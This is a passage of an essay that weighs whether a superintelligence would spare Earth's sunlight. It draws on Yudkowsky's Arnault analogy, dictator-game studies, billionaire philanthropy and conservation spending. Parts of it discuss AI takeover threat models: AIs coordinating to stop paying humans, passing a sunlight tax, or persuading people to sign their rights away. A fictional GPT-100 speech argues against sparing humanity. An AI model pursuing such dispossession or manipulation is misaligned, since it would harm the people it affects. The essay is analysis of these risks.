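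Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, put more weight on trade itself. They argue that today's law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, and whichever side attacked would lose the profits from all later deals. In the inequality, this raises T. The proposal works only as long as the AIs want something from people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that Salib and Goldstein envision AIs that still want to employ humans, for example to maintain data centers. That seems plausible for the first AIs with legal rights, but a superintelligence could presumably build robots to do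 that work.

Assadi's version doesn't need humans to be useful, so it is more promising in the long run. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread made the obvious reply. Even if AIs peacefully came to produce everything while humans lived on investments and taxes, the AIs could gain by agreeing to stop paying. Humans' safety would then depend on superintelligences being unable to organize this, which the commenter thought was a bad bet.

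The commenter who had brought up Costa Rica gave several reasons why it might not be. AIs would vary a great deal in ability, because smarter ones cost more to run, so there might be no clear line between productive AIs and unproductive humans. AIs might just as easily divide into workers and owners. There could be quadrillions of them, making any agreement hard to reach. And a few might pay for things because humans made them, as people buy novelty goods from the Amish. The other commenter wasn't persuaded, and replied that superintelligences might have solved the problem of aligning weaker AIs, so that huge numbers of them acted as one. Once technology had stopped changing, they might also be able to work out that robbing humans would set no dangerous precedent.

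The question of precedent seems to depend mostly on whether AIs would see humans as part of their own group. Ohioans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place. But in the early nineteenth century, British settlers in Tasmania, a case also discussed in the AXRP interview, took the island from its Aboriginal people and killed many of them, while still respecting each other's title deeds. History has many similar cases in which owners were safe from one another but outsiders were not safe from them. AIs could very easily distinguish themselves from humans in the same way.

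Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, explains why economic arguments tend to overlook this. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he argues that property depends on commitments that look wasteful in individual cases. Courts punish thieves even when the punishment costs more than the theft, and Britain fought for the Falkland Islands although no cost-benefit analysis could justify it. A reader replied that economists can account for such commitments with the theory of repeated games. That may be true, but someone still has to make the commitment and be strong enough to keep it, and humans facing a superintelligence would need other AIs to do both for them. Ngo also credits economic thinkers with correctly predicting that AI would spread through society and attract enormous investment. He suggests that economics may be the better guide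 while institutions are stable, but that power matters more over longer periods.

The AIs might not have to break the law. Ngo discusses the land value tax, which many economists like because it pushes land toward its most profitable use. He objects that it forces owners who live modestly on their own land to earn as much from it as a business would, or leave. If AIs could vote, they could pass a similar tax on sunlight and set it at what a superintelligence would pay for the light. People who had been living comfortably under their own sky would then owe this tax and have only cookies to pay it with.

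## One claimant or billions, giving or not taking

A stranger with nothing to sell could still ask Arnault for $77, and would probably get nothing. But that might have little to do with how much Arnault cares about strangers. He couldn't pay everyone who asked, for instance, and he might never see the request. If reasons like these explain why the stranger gets nothing, and they wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, the example is poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's thread therefore rewrote the request to make it more like humanity's.

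### How many others could ask for the same thing

One commenter thought Arnault would refuse because giving $77 to everyone would use up a very large part of his wealth. Giving that much to each of eight billion people would actually cost about $617 billion, over three times his fortune. If he gave away everything he owned in equal shares, each person would get about $21. So even if he cared a great deal about every human being, he couldn't give you $77 without treating you better than most of the others. But humans would need a superintelligence to spare only one Earth, not billions.

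The objection treats giving as a matter of rules. Arnault can obviously afford $77 once. He runs out of money only if his reason for paying you is an equally good reason to pay everyone else. Suppose N claimants have equally good claims, and each claim costs a share c of what the giver has. Treating them all alike then costs

N × c

Giving everyone in the world 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of Arnault's fortune would take 8 × 10⁹ × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 3.6 times the fortune. If humanity is the only claimant, the total share is still 4.5 parts in ten billion.

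Another commenter replied that humanity would be far from the only claimant. In the commenter's story, someone begs GPT-100, a distant descendant of today's language models, to spare Earth. GPT-100 answers that humans are just one of its many predecessors, and that if it gave them an Earth, the GPT-99s would want one too, then the GPT-98s and GPT-97s. It says it is more impressed by the early hominids who invented fire and language, and that it might prefer to help some struggling GPT-89s nearby.

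This reply is arithmetically weak. If GPT-100 gave an Earth's worth of sunlight to humanity and to each of ninety-nine earlier models, it would give up 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the Sun's output, or about $7,700 on Arnault's scale. The Sun could meet some 2.2 billion such claims. Earth has perhaps nine million species of plants, animals and other complex life, and giving each a planet's worth of light would take about 0.4 percent of the Sun's output, though most would presumably be happy to share the Earth they have. If the AI spread to other stars and found life there, each new claimant would have its own star's light to draw on. The claims would exceed the supply only if every copy of every old model wanted as much light as a planet, and a fair-minded AI could offer the copies much less.

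The more serious part of the reply is about why GPT-100 would choose humans at all. The commenter accuses the objector of picking one very specific beneficiary out of all the possible ones and assuming, without evidence, that the AI would pick it too. A third commenter made the same point as a proportion, saying that you are to every other human as humanity is to everything else an AI could care about. This point concerns V, the value the AI gets from human survival, and a small N doesn't raise V.

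Some commenters answered that humans are special. One called them the "biological bootloaders of AI", after the small program that starts a computer's operating system, and said that writing and industry are extraordinary events in history. Another pointed out that humans already exist. An AI never has to decide what to do about the countless beings it could create, the commenter argued, but it can't avoid affecting the people already here. The commenter added that deciding what to do about those people doesn't compete with what the AI does with the lifeless bulk of the universe.

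The point about existing seems the better of the two. An AI that spent its energy at random would almost certainly spend none of it on humanity, as Yudkowsky argued in his follow-up, but an AI that builds a shell around the Sun has to take Earth into account, so it will at least face the question of what happens to people. It may still decide not to spare them, just as a farmer may plough a field knowing that it is full of mice.

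Unlike all other claimants, humans made the AI, but only a mind that cares about its origins would treat this as a reason to spare them. One commenter proposed asking whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. He surely wouldn't, and he presumably wouldn't do it in secret either. But people love their mothers for more than having brought them into the world. They grow up with them, and evolution has shaped children to form such bonds. Our remote ancestors also brought us into the world, and few of us feel much for them. An AI might feel as little for its makers, or nothing at all.

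The objection about numbers therefore weakens Arnault as an illustration, since he could be quite kind and still refuse. It doesn't affect the underlying argument, which is about an AI with no kindness.

### Asking to keep what one has

The most sympathetic version of the request came from a commenter who replaced the stranger with a former owner. In this version, you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault took it over against your will and built it up until it made $170 billion a year. Now you ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you won't starve. The commenter expects the real Arnault would agree. Humanity is asking to keep something it already has, and granting that doesn't commit anyone to giving money to the whole world. The commenter accepts that the result may not carry over to a superintelligence, and says only that Yudkowsky should have chosen a different example.

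That is probably right about Arnault. The pension version also compares income with income, which the original analogy doesn't. But it changes several other things. You are no longer a stranger, because he got rich from your company. He has wronged you, you had the money first, and you will die without it. If he agreed to pay, we wouldn't know which of these had persuaded him. For example, he might pay out of guilt over the takeover, which wouldn't help people dealing with an AI that feels no guilt.

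Another commenter replied that a sympathetic example would change the subject, because Yudkowsky is writing about an AI unmoved by such requests. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it weakens the analogy. Arnault was supposed to be a familiar example of someone who won't give up a tiny share of his wealth, yet a slightly different request would probably persuade him to.

Letting people keep their sunlight also requires action, because the shell needs a gap that follows Earth. Human builders have faced smaller versions of this choice, and in the two cases below the neighbour's legal rights decided the outcome, rather than the builder's sympathy. In the 1950s the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach began a fourteen-storey addition that would shade the pool of its neighbour, the Eden Roc, on winter afternoons. The Eden Roc sued, but in 1959 a Florida appeals court ruled that it had no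 legal right to the sunlight, and the tower went up. In Seattle, an elderly woman named Edith Macefield turned down an offer of about $1 million for her little house in 2006. She owned the land, so the developers left a gap for the house and built a commercial block around it.

So having something first does protect people, but largely because courts enforce their claims. An AI that no court could overrule would respect those claims only if it cared about ownership for its own sake, or cared about others who did. It would also have to refrain from cheating. One commenter asked how a society could respect dogs' property rights when nobody could confirm that a dog had made a deal without being swindled out of everything. Similarly, a superintelligence might get all the sunlight without breaking a law, if it could talk people into signing it away.

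### What people do when they can take

Economists have tested how much the difference between giving and not taking matters to people. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, recruited University of Maryland students and split them between two rooms. Everyone got $5. Each student in one room got another $5 and became a dictator, paired at random with a partner in the other room. In the ordinary version, dictators could give any or none of the extra $5, but couldn't take anything. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from their partner, and a third could take up to $5, which was all the partner had.

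List also ran a version in which everyone first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting and handling mail for a charity's fundraising campaign. The dictators earned $10 and their partners earned $5, and the dictators could then give or take up to $5.

| What dictators could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Median transfer to partner | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
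| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, after everyone had worked | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

The option to take a single dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything. This is odd if people give because they want their partner to have more money, since someone who would rather give $1 than keep everything should still prefer that when a more selfish option is added. List suggests that the available choices affect what people regard as decent. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, and it may feel shabby to someone who has just received free money and been invited to share it. Giving nothing looks respectable when the dictator could have taken money from the partner instead.

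Nicholas Bardsley had run a similar experiment before List, in which some dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. There too, adding the option to take could turn giving into taking. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, concludes that this kind of giving doesn't reveal a fixed concern for what happens to others. He suggests that people may judge each option by comparison with the rest, or that their giving may be an artefact of the laboratory, where participants pick up on what seems to be expected of them. He thinks his data favour the second explanation.

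The result seems robust. Most of these experiments used students in rich Western countries, but Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, tested 165 dictators in Botswana and also found that average giving fell significantly when they could take. Confusion about whose money it is isn't the only cause, because when other experimenters made ownership explicit, the share of dictators who gave still dropped from about 75 percent to about 35 percent once they could take.

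This weakens the case for using dictator games to show that the powerful are generous. For the pension version, though, the fall in giving matters less than the amount of taking, because humanity would be content with a transfer of zero. In the two games with a $5 limit, the median dictator took $4.50 of the partner's $5 when the money was a windfall. When everyone had worked for the money, nearly three quarters of dictators left their partner's earnings alone, although they were free to take them. Of the 47 dictators, 31 neither gave nor took, three gave something, and 13 took.

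Having the money first therefore gave partners little protection in List's experiment, while having worked for it gave them a good deal more. The dictators had worked too, so their own earnings may also have affected how they behaved. The founder in the pension version built the company, and so resembles the partners who sorted mail. It is less clear that humanity does. People have worked hard on their farms and cities, but nobody worked for the sunlight, and an AI that built the shell would have done all the work of collecting it.

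The small size of the sunlight share is more encouraging. List suggests thinking of the discomfort of taking as a moral cost. If this cost is worth m dollars to a dictator, the dictator takes an amount t only when

t > m

Nearly twice as many students took $5 when they were allowed to as took $1 when that was the most they could take, which fits the idea that many people's scruples are worth between $1 and $5. If the value of those scruples (m) stays the same as the amount available to take (t) shrinks, hardly anyone with scruples would take a trivial amount. If the Sun's whole output were the dictator's $10, Earth's sunlight would be worth about half a millionth of a cent, so even very weak scruples would be enough to make a person leave it alone.

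This seems to be the best case for the pension version, which requires only a slight reluctance to take. In the earlier inequality, m is part of V and t is C, so an AI with even a faint dislike of robbing people might spare them. But List suspects that nearly all the students would have taken the full $5 given full anonymity and the right wording, which suggests that m depends heavily on who is watching.

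### A stranger's convenience or a species' survival

The commenter who brought up the number of claimants also thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of an alien species that posed no threat. That is easy to believe, because most people respond to need, and humanity is asking for its life, whereas the stranger in Yudkowsky's analogy just gets some extra money.

The difference can be put into the inequality. Let B be the good that a gift does to those who receive it, in dollars, and let w be the weight that the giver attaches to their good compared with the giver's own. Then

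V = w × B

A stranger gets about $77 of good from $77, so V exceeds C only if w is above 1, meaning Arnault would have to care more about the stranger's money than about his own. To spend $77 on saving a species of eight billion, he would only have to value each life at a millionth of a cent. He could therefore refuse to send a stranger money and still have a w far larger than he would need to save humanity.

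However, a larger B helps only if w is above zero. People can easily forget this because they rarely meet anyone who would give no weight to a plea for survival.

High stakes might even count against humans if the AI cared about minds in general. Earth receives about 22 megawatts of sunlight per person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI that could run other minds as efficiently could support about a million of them on one person's share. If it valued them as much as it valued people, it might close the gap in its shell out of benevolence. GPT-100's preference for the needy GPT-89s is a milder version of this. The AI could keep everyone alive on far less than Earth's sunlight, but then it would be choosing how people lived. To leave Earth as it is, it would have to give special weight to existing people and what they want.

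The condition that the aliens be no threat also matters, because humans might build a second superintelligence.

### Attention and precedent

A busy man may refuse a small request because considering it costs more than granting it. Suppose Arnault valued his working time at $5,000 an hour, which is surely too little. Spending a minute on your letter would cost him $83, more than the $77 you are asking for. The sensible policy is to have someone throw out all such letters unread, so even a kind billionaire might well refuse you without considering whether you deserved the money.

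A superintelligence wouldn't have this excuse. A human brain thinking for a thousand years would use about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in four millionths of a second. At that rate, the AI could give humanity's request more consideration than any person has ever given to anything, and use almost no energy doing so. It would also have only one Earth to consider, while Arnault could get letters from billions of people.

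But if Arnault throws your letter away, you keep what you had, whereas an AI that builds its shell without considering Earth takes away the daylight. Humans need the AI both to consider them and to care about what it finds. Considering them takes the AI little effort, but that only makes the first more likely.

Precedent is another reason for Arnault to refuse. If he sent $77 to one stranger and the news got out, he would get many more letters, and he would find it awkward to explain why the next person should get nothing. A firm rule against paying strangers avoids both problems. GPT-100 gives a similar reason, that the GPT-99s will want an Earth too.

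Precedent, like attention, gives Arnault a reason to refuse that a superintelligence might not have. Granting one request makes later ones harder to refuse only if other claimants hear of it and can put pressure on the giver. Arnault would face letters and public complaints, and he may feel bad about treating similar people differently. An AI without that discomfort could spare Earth and ignore every later request. Powerful rivals might cite its generosity in their own demands, but they would presumably rely on their power whether or not it had been kind to humans.

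The table compares the different versions of the request. The answers about people are guesses, except in the two rows from List's experiments.

| Version | What changes | What a human would probably do | What the AI would have to care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for $77 | Nothing; this is Yudkowsky's version | Refuse, or never read the letter | This particular stranger |
| Everyone alive asks for $77 | Eight billion equal claims | Refuse, because the money would run out | No amount of caring would be enough |
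| A founder asks to keep $77 a year | Earlier ownership, a past wrong and the risk of starvation | Agree | Ownership, past wrongs or the founder's life |
| A partner holds $5 of free money | The dictator can take it | Take most of it | The partner, or how taking looks to others |
| A partner holds $5 of earned money | The partner has worked for it | Leave it alone, in nearly three cases out of four | Whether people have earned what they have |
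| Arnault can gain $77 by killing his mother | The victim brought him into the world | Refuse to kill her | Its makers, as a child cares about a parent |
| A harmless alien species needs $77 to survive | The stakes | Pay | The survival of beings that already exist |

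## What rich people give, and what people spare for the weak

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky writes that in real life Arnault says no to the request for $77. He gives no evidence for this, and nobody seems to have asked Arnault, but it is very likely true. However, Arnault's larger gifts are public, and one commenter pointed out that he had given eight-figure sums to charity. Anyone who expected a man that rich to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right.

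### Arnault's gifts

His best-known gift was for repairs to Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris after the fire of 15 April 2019. Within hours, LVMH, the luxury group he runs, and the Arnault family together pledged €200 million, according to a Reuters story in The Star (2019). *It's official* (Sansom, 2019) reported that he signed the final agreement that September, with the payments to follow over several years. Critics suspected he wanted a tax break, but he told shareholders that the firm had already reached its limit for such breaks by building a Paris museum, the Louis Vuitton Foundation.

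In 2023 the Arnault family gave €10 million to Les Restos du Cœur, a charity that supplies about 35 percent of France's food aid. The charity needed €35 million to break even, Luxus Plus reports. In June 2026 Arnault gave €50 million to the École Polytechnique, the engineering school he attended, for an institute of mathematics and basic science. RTL's *Un don historique de 50 millions d'euros* (2026) says he wanted to write his name into the school's history.

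These three gifts total €260 million, or roughly $300 million, although LVMH's other shareholders paid for part of the first. A commenter on the thread had estimated Arnault's lifetime giving at around $100 million and called that about 0.1 percent of his wealth. With a fortune of $170 billion, the share is closer to 0.06 percent, which is still 1.3 million times the sunlight share.

Arnault's fortune fell from $200.9 billion to $131.1 billion in the year to December 2026 on Bloomberg's index, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Миллиардер потерял за год треть состояния и перестал быть богатейшим европейцем* (2026). The share of it that was worth $77 when Yudkowsky wrote is now worth about $60. Arnault lost enough that year to send $77 to 900 million people, and he also made one of the largest gifts of his life. That fits Yudkowsky's view that how much Arnault has explains very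 little about what he pays for.

"Arnault says no" combines two predictions that need separate evidence. The first is that he won't give a tiny share of his fortune to anything outside his own interests. This is false unless every gift to a cathedral or a soup kitchen counts as self-interest, and the commenter who wrote the GPT-100 speech does call his charity the usual elite signalling. The second is that he won't give it to you, and his record supports that. He could have given $77 each to almost four million strangers with the money he donated to a cathedral, a food charity and a school.

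Some strangers did get a little of Arnault's money, though. Les Restos du Cœur had fed about 1.3 million people in the year before his gift, so the €10 million came to nearly €8 for each of them. He didn't know who they were, but they benefited because they belonged to a group he was willing to help, hungry people in France. Humanity could likewise benefit without being singled out if it belonged to a larger group that a superintelligence cared about, such as living things or beings that can suffer. But the food charity got a twentieth of what the cathedral got, and less than a third of the €35 million it needed. Arnault could have paid the full amount with about 0.02 percent of his fortune.

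### What other billionaires give

Arnault is one man, and he gives fairly little for his wealth. Forbes estimates how much the 400 richest Americans have given over their lifetimes, excluding money still in their own foundations. In its 2025 figures, reprinted by Graphic Online, the total was 4.6 percent of their combined wealth, down from 5 percent the year before. Three quarters had given away less than 5 percent, and 40 percent had given away less than 1 percent. Several admitted they had given nothing.

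Giving varies enormously between individuals. The American figures below are Forbes estimates from ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026). Arnault's row uses the three gifts above and his fortune in December 2026.

| Person | Lifetime giving | Share of wealth | Multiple of the sunlight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Buffett | $68.3 billion | 31.87% | 700 million |
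| Steve Ballmer | $6.5 billion | 4.41% | 97 million |
| Jeff Bezos | $4.7 billion | 1.85% | 41 million |
| Larry Ellison | $1.0 billion | 0.41% | 9 million |
| Bernard Arnault | about $0.3 billion | 0.2% | 5 million |
| Elon Musk | $0.5 billion | 0.06% | 1.3 million |
| Larry Page | $0.1 billion | 0.03% | 660,000 |

Page, a co-founder of Google, comes last in this table, but the share of his wealth he has given away is still several hundred thousand times the share of sunlight that Earth would need. For someone with exactly $1 billion, the equivalent of Earth's share is 45 cents, so a single 50-cent donation would exceed it.

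Being richer doesn't reliably make people give more. Only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest Americans, according to Fortune (2026). TBS's *America's most generous givers* reports that the country's 25 leading philanthropists had given $275 billion by the end of 2025, $34 billion more than a year earlier. That was 14 percent of their wealth, the lowest share since 2021, because their fortunes grew faster than their giving.

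The Giving Pledge shows the same thing over a longer period. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded it in 2010, and its members promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) followed up the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. It found that 32 were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had risen by 283 percent, or 166 percent after inflation. Only one living couple from that first year, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. Of the 22 American signers who had died by 2025, including some who joined later, eight had kept the promise. One signer, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive.

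Collins and colleagues work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns against inequality, and they call the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable". That seems harsh on the living signers, who still have time. The first-year signers had also given an estimated $206 billion together, though 80 percent of it went to private foundations, which may take years to pass it on. For the question about sunlight, half a fortune is about a billion times too high a standard anyway. It matters more that these people had publicly promised to give and had more money each year to give, yet most of them still didn't keep up. When a fortune quadruples, a gift of the same size takes up a quarter of the share it did before. If people gave because the cost was low, their giving should have risen faster than their wealth.

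### Two experiments with rich people

Figures for total giving can't show how a rich person would treat one stranger who needed very little. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy came closer to testing this in *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015). They had clients of a Dutch bank who held at least €1 million in their accounts play dictator games with €100. Some of the millionaires were paired with a person on a low income, and others with another millionaire.

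The millionaires gave their poorer partners about €71 on average, and nearly half gave the full €100. Dictators in Engel's pooled experiments gave 28 percent. The millionaires gave less to other millionaires, so they were evidently responding to need, not just giving away money that meant little to them. Smeets and his colleagues also ran a version in which the partner could reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. People usually offer more when the other side can punish a low offer, but these millionaires gave more to poor partners who couldn't reject it. Perhaps the threat of rejection made them think of the exchange as a negotiation.

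This is the best evidence that Arnault's silence toward strangers may have more to do with his circumstances than with his feelings. If someone sat him down with a poor person and a small sum of money, he might well hand it over. But the experiment is limited because the researchers supplied the money, and the millionaires had volunteered and knew their choices would be recorded.

In a 2021 study, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested how rich and poor people behave when they don't think anyone is watching. They delivered transparent envelopes to rich and poor homes in a Dutch city, as if the post had gone astray. Each envelope was addressed to someone else and visibly held €5 or €20. Some held the money as a banknote, which anyone could spend, and others as a payment card that only the addressee could use. The researchers counted how many envelopes people sent on.

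Earlier work, including 2012 studies by the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues, had suggested that richer people behave worse toward others. Andreoni and his colleagues found the opposite in their raw data, where rich households returned about twice as large a share of the envelopes as poor ones. But poor households needed the cash more, and they were less likely to return an envelope when money was tight toward the end of a pay period. After allowing for these pressures, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about the stranger.

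V was about the same for both groups, but C was lower for the rich because giving up €20 was a smaller sacrifice for them, so more of them returned the envelope. Greater wealth helped here because V was already above zero. Returning the envelope is also closer to sparing sunlight than giving a gift is, since the household only had to let the addressee have their own money. Even so, some rich households didn't return the envelope, though they would hardly have missed the money.

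### Cows and the one-in-a-million estimate

A poor person in Holland is still a fellow human with a vote and access to a lawyer. Humans might be much weaker than that compared with a superintelligence, so how people treat animals may be a better comparison. Christiano makes this comparison in his objection to Soares. He uses "kindness" to mean giving some weight, however small, to what existing weak agents themselves want, and he argues that people clearly have some of it.

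Christiano gives the example of cows. Besides liking how cows look, people care a little about real cows getting what they want, and try to work out what that is. Someone who cared only about looks could replace the cows with prettier cow-shaped objects and be happier with the result. Christiano accepts that people kill cows, but says they do it because it is useful for something else and wouldn't do it for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. He thinks humanity collectively would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist, with cows getting only a small part of this.

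A millionth is about 2,200 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, so an AI with that much kindness could easily spare Earth's sunlight. The estimate is also easy to check roughly. The world produces about $117 trillion of goods and services a year, and a millionth of that is $117 million.

Lewis Bollard, who directs farm-animal grants at the American funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that the world spends under $300 million a year on advocacy for farm animals. This alone is two or three millionths of world economic output. People also accept higher prices for the animals' sake. In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved a law that bans the sale of eggs from caged hens. The United States now has more than 100 million hens outside cages. Each of their eggs costs roughly two cents more to produce, for a total of about $700 million a year.

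Spending on wildlife is far larger. In *Financing Nature* (2020), Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conserving nature in 2019. If the weak include poor people in other countries, foreign aid counts too.

| Spending | Amount a year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy for farm animals | under $300 million | 2 to 3 |
| Extra cost of cage-free eggs in the United States | about $700 million | 6 |
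| Conservation of nature (2019) | $124–143 billion | 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Foreign aid from rich countries (2024) | $212 billion | 1,900 |

Much of the conservation money has little to do with what animals want. It protects water supplies, fisheries and tourism, and it generally aims to save species, not individual animals. Between 1997 and 2006, conservationists in the Galápagos Islands shot well over 100,000 goats to save the vegetation that giant tortoises eat. For a related reason, Soares doubts that people are even one-millionth kind in Christiano's sense, since what they do for the weak tends to follow their own ideas of what is good. But even if only one percent of conservation spending were for the animals themselves, that would still be about fifteen millionths.

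Christiano's estimate therefore seems right, and is probably too low. But it is less comforting than it sounds, because it counts what people spend on the weak without subtracting the harm people do to them. Deutz and colleagues also estimated that governments spend between $274 billion and $542 billion a year on subsidies that damage nature, at least twice what the world spends on conserving it. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them chickens. The $300 million for advocacy is about a third of a cent per animal. An ordinary American battery cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of letter paper.

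An AI could likewise devote a millionth of its resources to what humans want, far more than it would give up by leaving them their sunlight, and still harm them badly to get something it wanted more.

Beef and milk are worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so C is large in the inequality and cows don't refute Christiano. Male chicks are a better test of his claim. Males of laying breeds can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill around seven billion of them a year, usually on their first day. Machines can now identify the sex of an embryo inside the egg, so hatcheries can discard male eggs before they hatch. This adds roughly a cent to the price of each egg people eat. Germany has banned the killing of male chicks since 2022, but most countries still allow it.

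A cent per egg is an almost insignificant reason to kill a chick. But across the 1.7 trillion or so eggs produced worldwide each year, it adds up to about $17 billion, or around 150 millionths of world output. So the killing is consistent with humanity being willing to give up a few millionths of its wealth for farm animals, but not 150. This suggests a rough upper limit to this kind of kindness, and the share of the sun's light that reaches Earth is far below that limit.

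### Cheap rescues that nobody made

The fairest test would be whether humanity would give up the same share of its resources to keep a weak species alive as a superintelligence would give up to leave Earth its sunlight. That share of the whole world's output is about $53,000 a year.

Often it pays much more. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. Biologists later caught every wild bird and bred them in captivity, and there are now more than 500. This costs around $5 million a year, almost a hundred times $53,000, for a vulture that most people will never see and nobody can eat or sell.

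The Australian government acted too late to save the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat that weighed about as much as a small coin and lived only on that island, its territory in the Indian Ocean. Biologists recorded the bat's decline from the 1990s onward and urged the government to start a captive colony while there were still bats to catch. The government agreed in July 2009, but when the rescue team arrived in August, it found only one bat and failed to catch it. Nobody has detected the species there since 26 August 2009.

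A small colony might have cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which is several billionths of world output. John Woinarski and colleagues (2017) examined this loss together with those of the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent from a tiny island in the Torres Strait, and the Christmas Island forest skink. Australia lost all three within about five years. The researchers judged that the extinctions were foreseeable and probably preventable, and they blamed weak laws, slow decisions and unclear responsibility more than a lack of money.

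This slowness partly excuses humanity, because officials who act too late aren't necessarily indifferent. It also limits what we can learn about AI from the case, because a superintelligence wouldn't take years to answer a letter about bats. But the slowness suggests how little people cared, since the same government can act within days when it thinks something is urgent.

Donal McCarthy and colleagues (2012) similarly estimated that reducing the extinction risk of all known threatened species would cost between $3.4 billion and $4.8 billion a year, or about 45 to 65 millionths of world output at the time. For threatened birds, which people like more than most animals, existing funds covered only about 12 percent of the need. Protecting all the important sites for wildlife would cost much more, about $76 billion a year. The world already spends more than that on conservation, but it doesn't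 direct the money to the species closest to disappearing.

People are not much more generous to other people who are poor and far away. In 2024 the rich countries that report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gave 0.33 percent of their national income in official aid. The United Nations has asked them for 0.7 percent since 1970, and only a few have ever reached it. The OECD expected aid to fall by another 9 to 17 percent in 2025, when the United States closed its main aid agency. About an eighth of the 2024 total was spent inside the donor countries, on housing and feeding refugees.

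A third of one percent is still more than seven million times the sunlight share. Yet malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young African children, even though the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best programmes against it can save a life for about $5,000. Few donors would say that a child's life is worth less than that, but they have other things to spend the money on, other causes to choose from and no particular child in front of them.

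Most donors care about other people, but children still die of malaria, even though saving a life costs very little and means everything to the person saved. The malaria figures therefore suggest that a superintelligence that cared about humans might not spare them just because they had so much to lose. However, a superintelligence with even a weak concern for humans would face a simpler decision than these donors do, because no one else would be responsible for sparing Earth.

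### National parks

The commenter who wrote the GPT-100 speech anticipated an appeal to conservation. GPT-100 asks whether humans set aside Africa for the remaining wild primates, and answers that they kept only low-value fragments of land as national parks, mostly for their own pleasure and when they didn't have to give up too much.

Another commenter answered, correctly, that Earth probably makes up no more of the solar system's planetary mass than national parks do of Earth's land. Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets, while governments now protect 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters in some form, according to the *Protected Planet Report 2024*. The contrast is even greater for sunlight. If the Sun's total output were scaled to Earth's land area, the sunlight that reaches Earth would cover just under seven hectares, less than any mid-sized city park.

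The next commenter replied that the comparison changes if you weight the land by what it produces. The person they were answering objected that parks will always look unproductive, because nobody may build, mine or log in them. This is a good objection, because the sacrifice is what the land could have earned without protection, and a park's present output can't show that. A third commenter added that many parks are near large American cities, where the land could have earned a great deal.

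Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff avoided the problem in *High and Far* (2009) by looking at features of land that don't change when it becomes a park. They compared protected with unprotected land in 147 countries. In most of them, protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. Countries have mostly protected the land that farmers and builders wanted least. So GPT-100 is right about the general pattern, although the parks near cities are exceptions.

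Land can also lose its protection when it becomes more valuable. Yosemite became a national park in 1890, and it included the Hetch Hetchy Valley, which the naturalist John Muir thought almost as fine as Yosemite Valley. San Francisco wanted Hetch Hetchy for a reservoir, and in 1913 Congress let the city build a dam there. The valley has been under water since the 1920s. More recently, Kenya compromised by building a railway through Nairobi National Park on a long viaduct, so that wildlife could pass underneath.

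Joppa and Pfaff's pattern is bad news for Earth at first. A superintelligence would start out here, where the factories, the power stations and the easiest raw materials are, so Earth would be like land in the middle of a city. Once the AI had spread through the solar system, Earth would be more like a distant mountain that hardly anyone wants to build on. If the AI treated weak creatures as people do, humanity would probably be in the most danger at the beginning, when leaving Earth alone meant giving up the largest share of what the AI had.

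### What each side may infer

Christiano and others who expect some mercy can fairly say that powerful humans often give up tiny shares of their wealth for others. Almost every billionaire has done so, most of the Dutch millionaires gave some to a stranger, and humanity as a whole spends far more than a millionth of its income on creatures that can't return the favor. If a superintelligence cared about the weak as much as an average person does, the energy it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight would be a poor reason to expect the worst. Even an AI with a thousandth of the kindness that Christiano attributes to humanity would be willing to give up twice that much.

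Yudkowsky can fairly say that none of this makes a particular rescue likely just because it is cheap. Arnault gave money to a cathedral but has given none to you. Australia could have saved a bat species for less than the price of a house in Sydney but didn't act in time. In these cases the money was available and the recipients were harmless, and the outcome depended on whether someone with the power to help wanted to badly enough. All human giving also involves human feelings, so the record can show how far a little kindness goes, but not whether an AI would have any.

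## Why people give, and how much depends on other people

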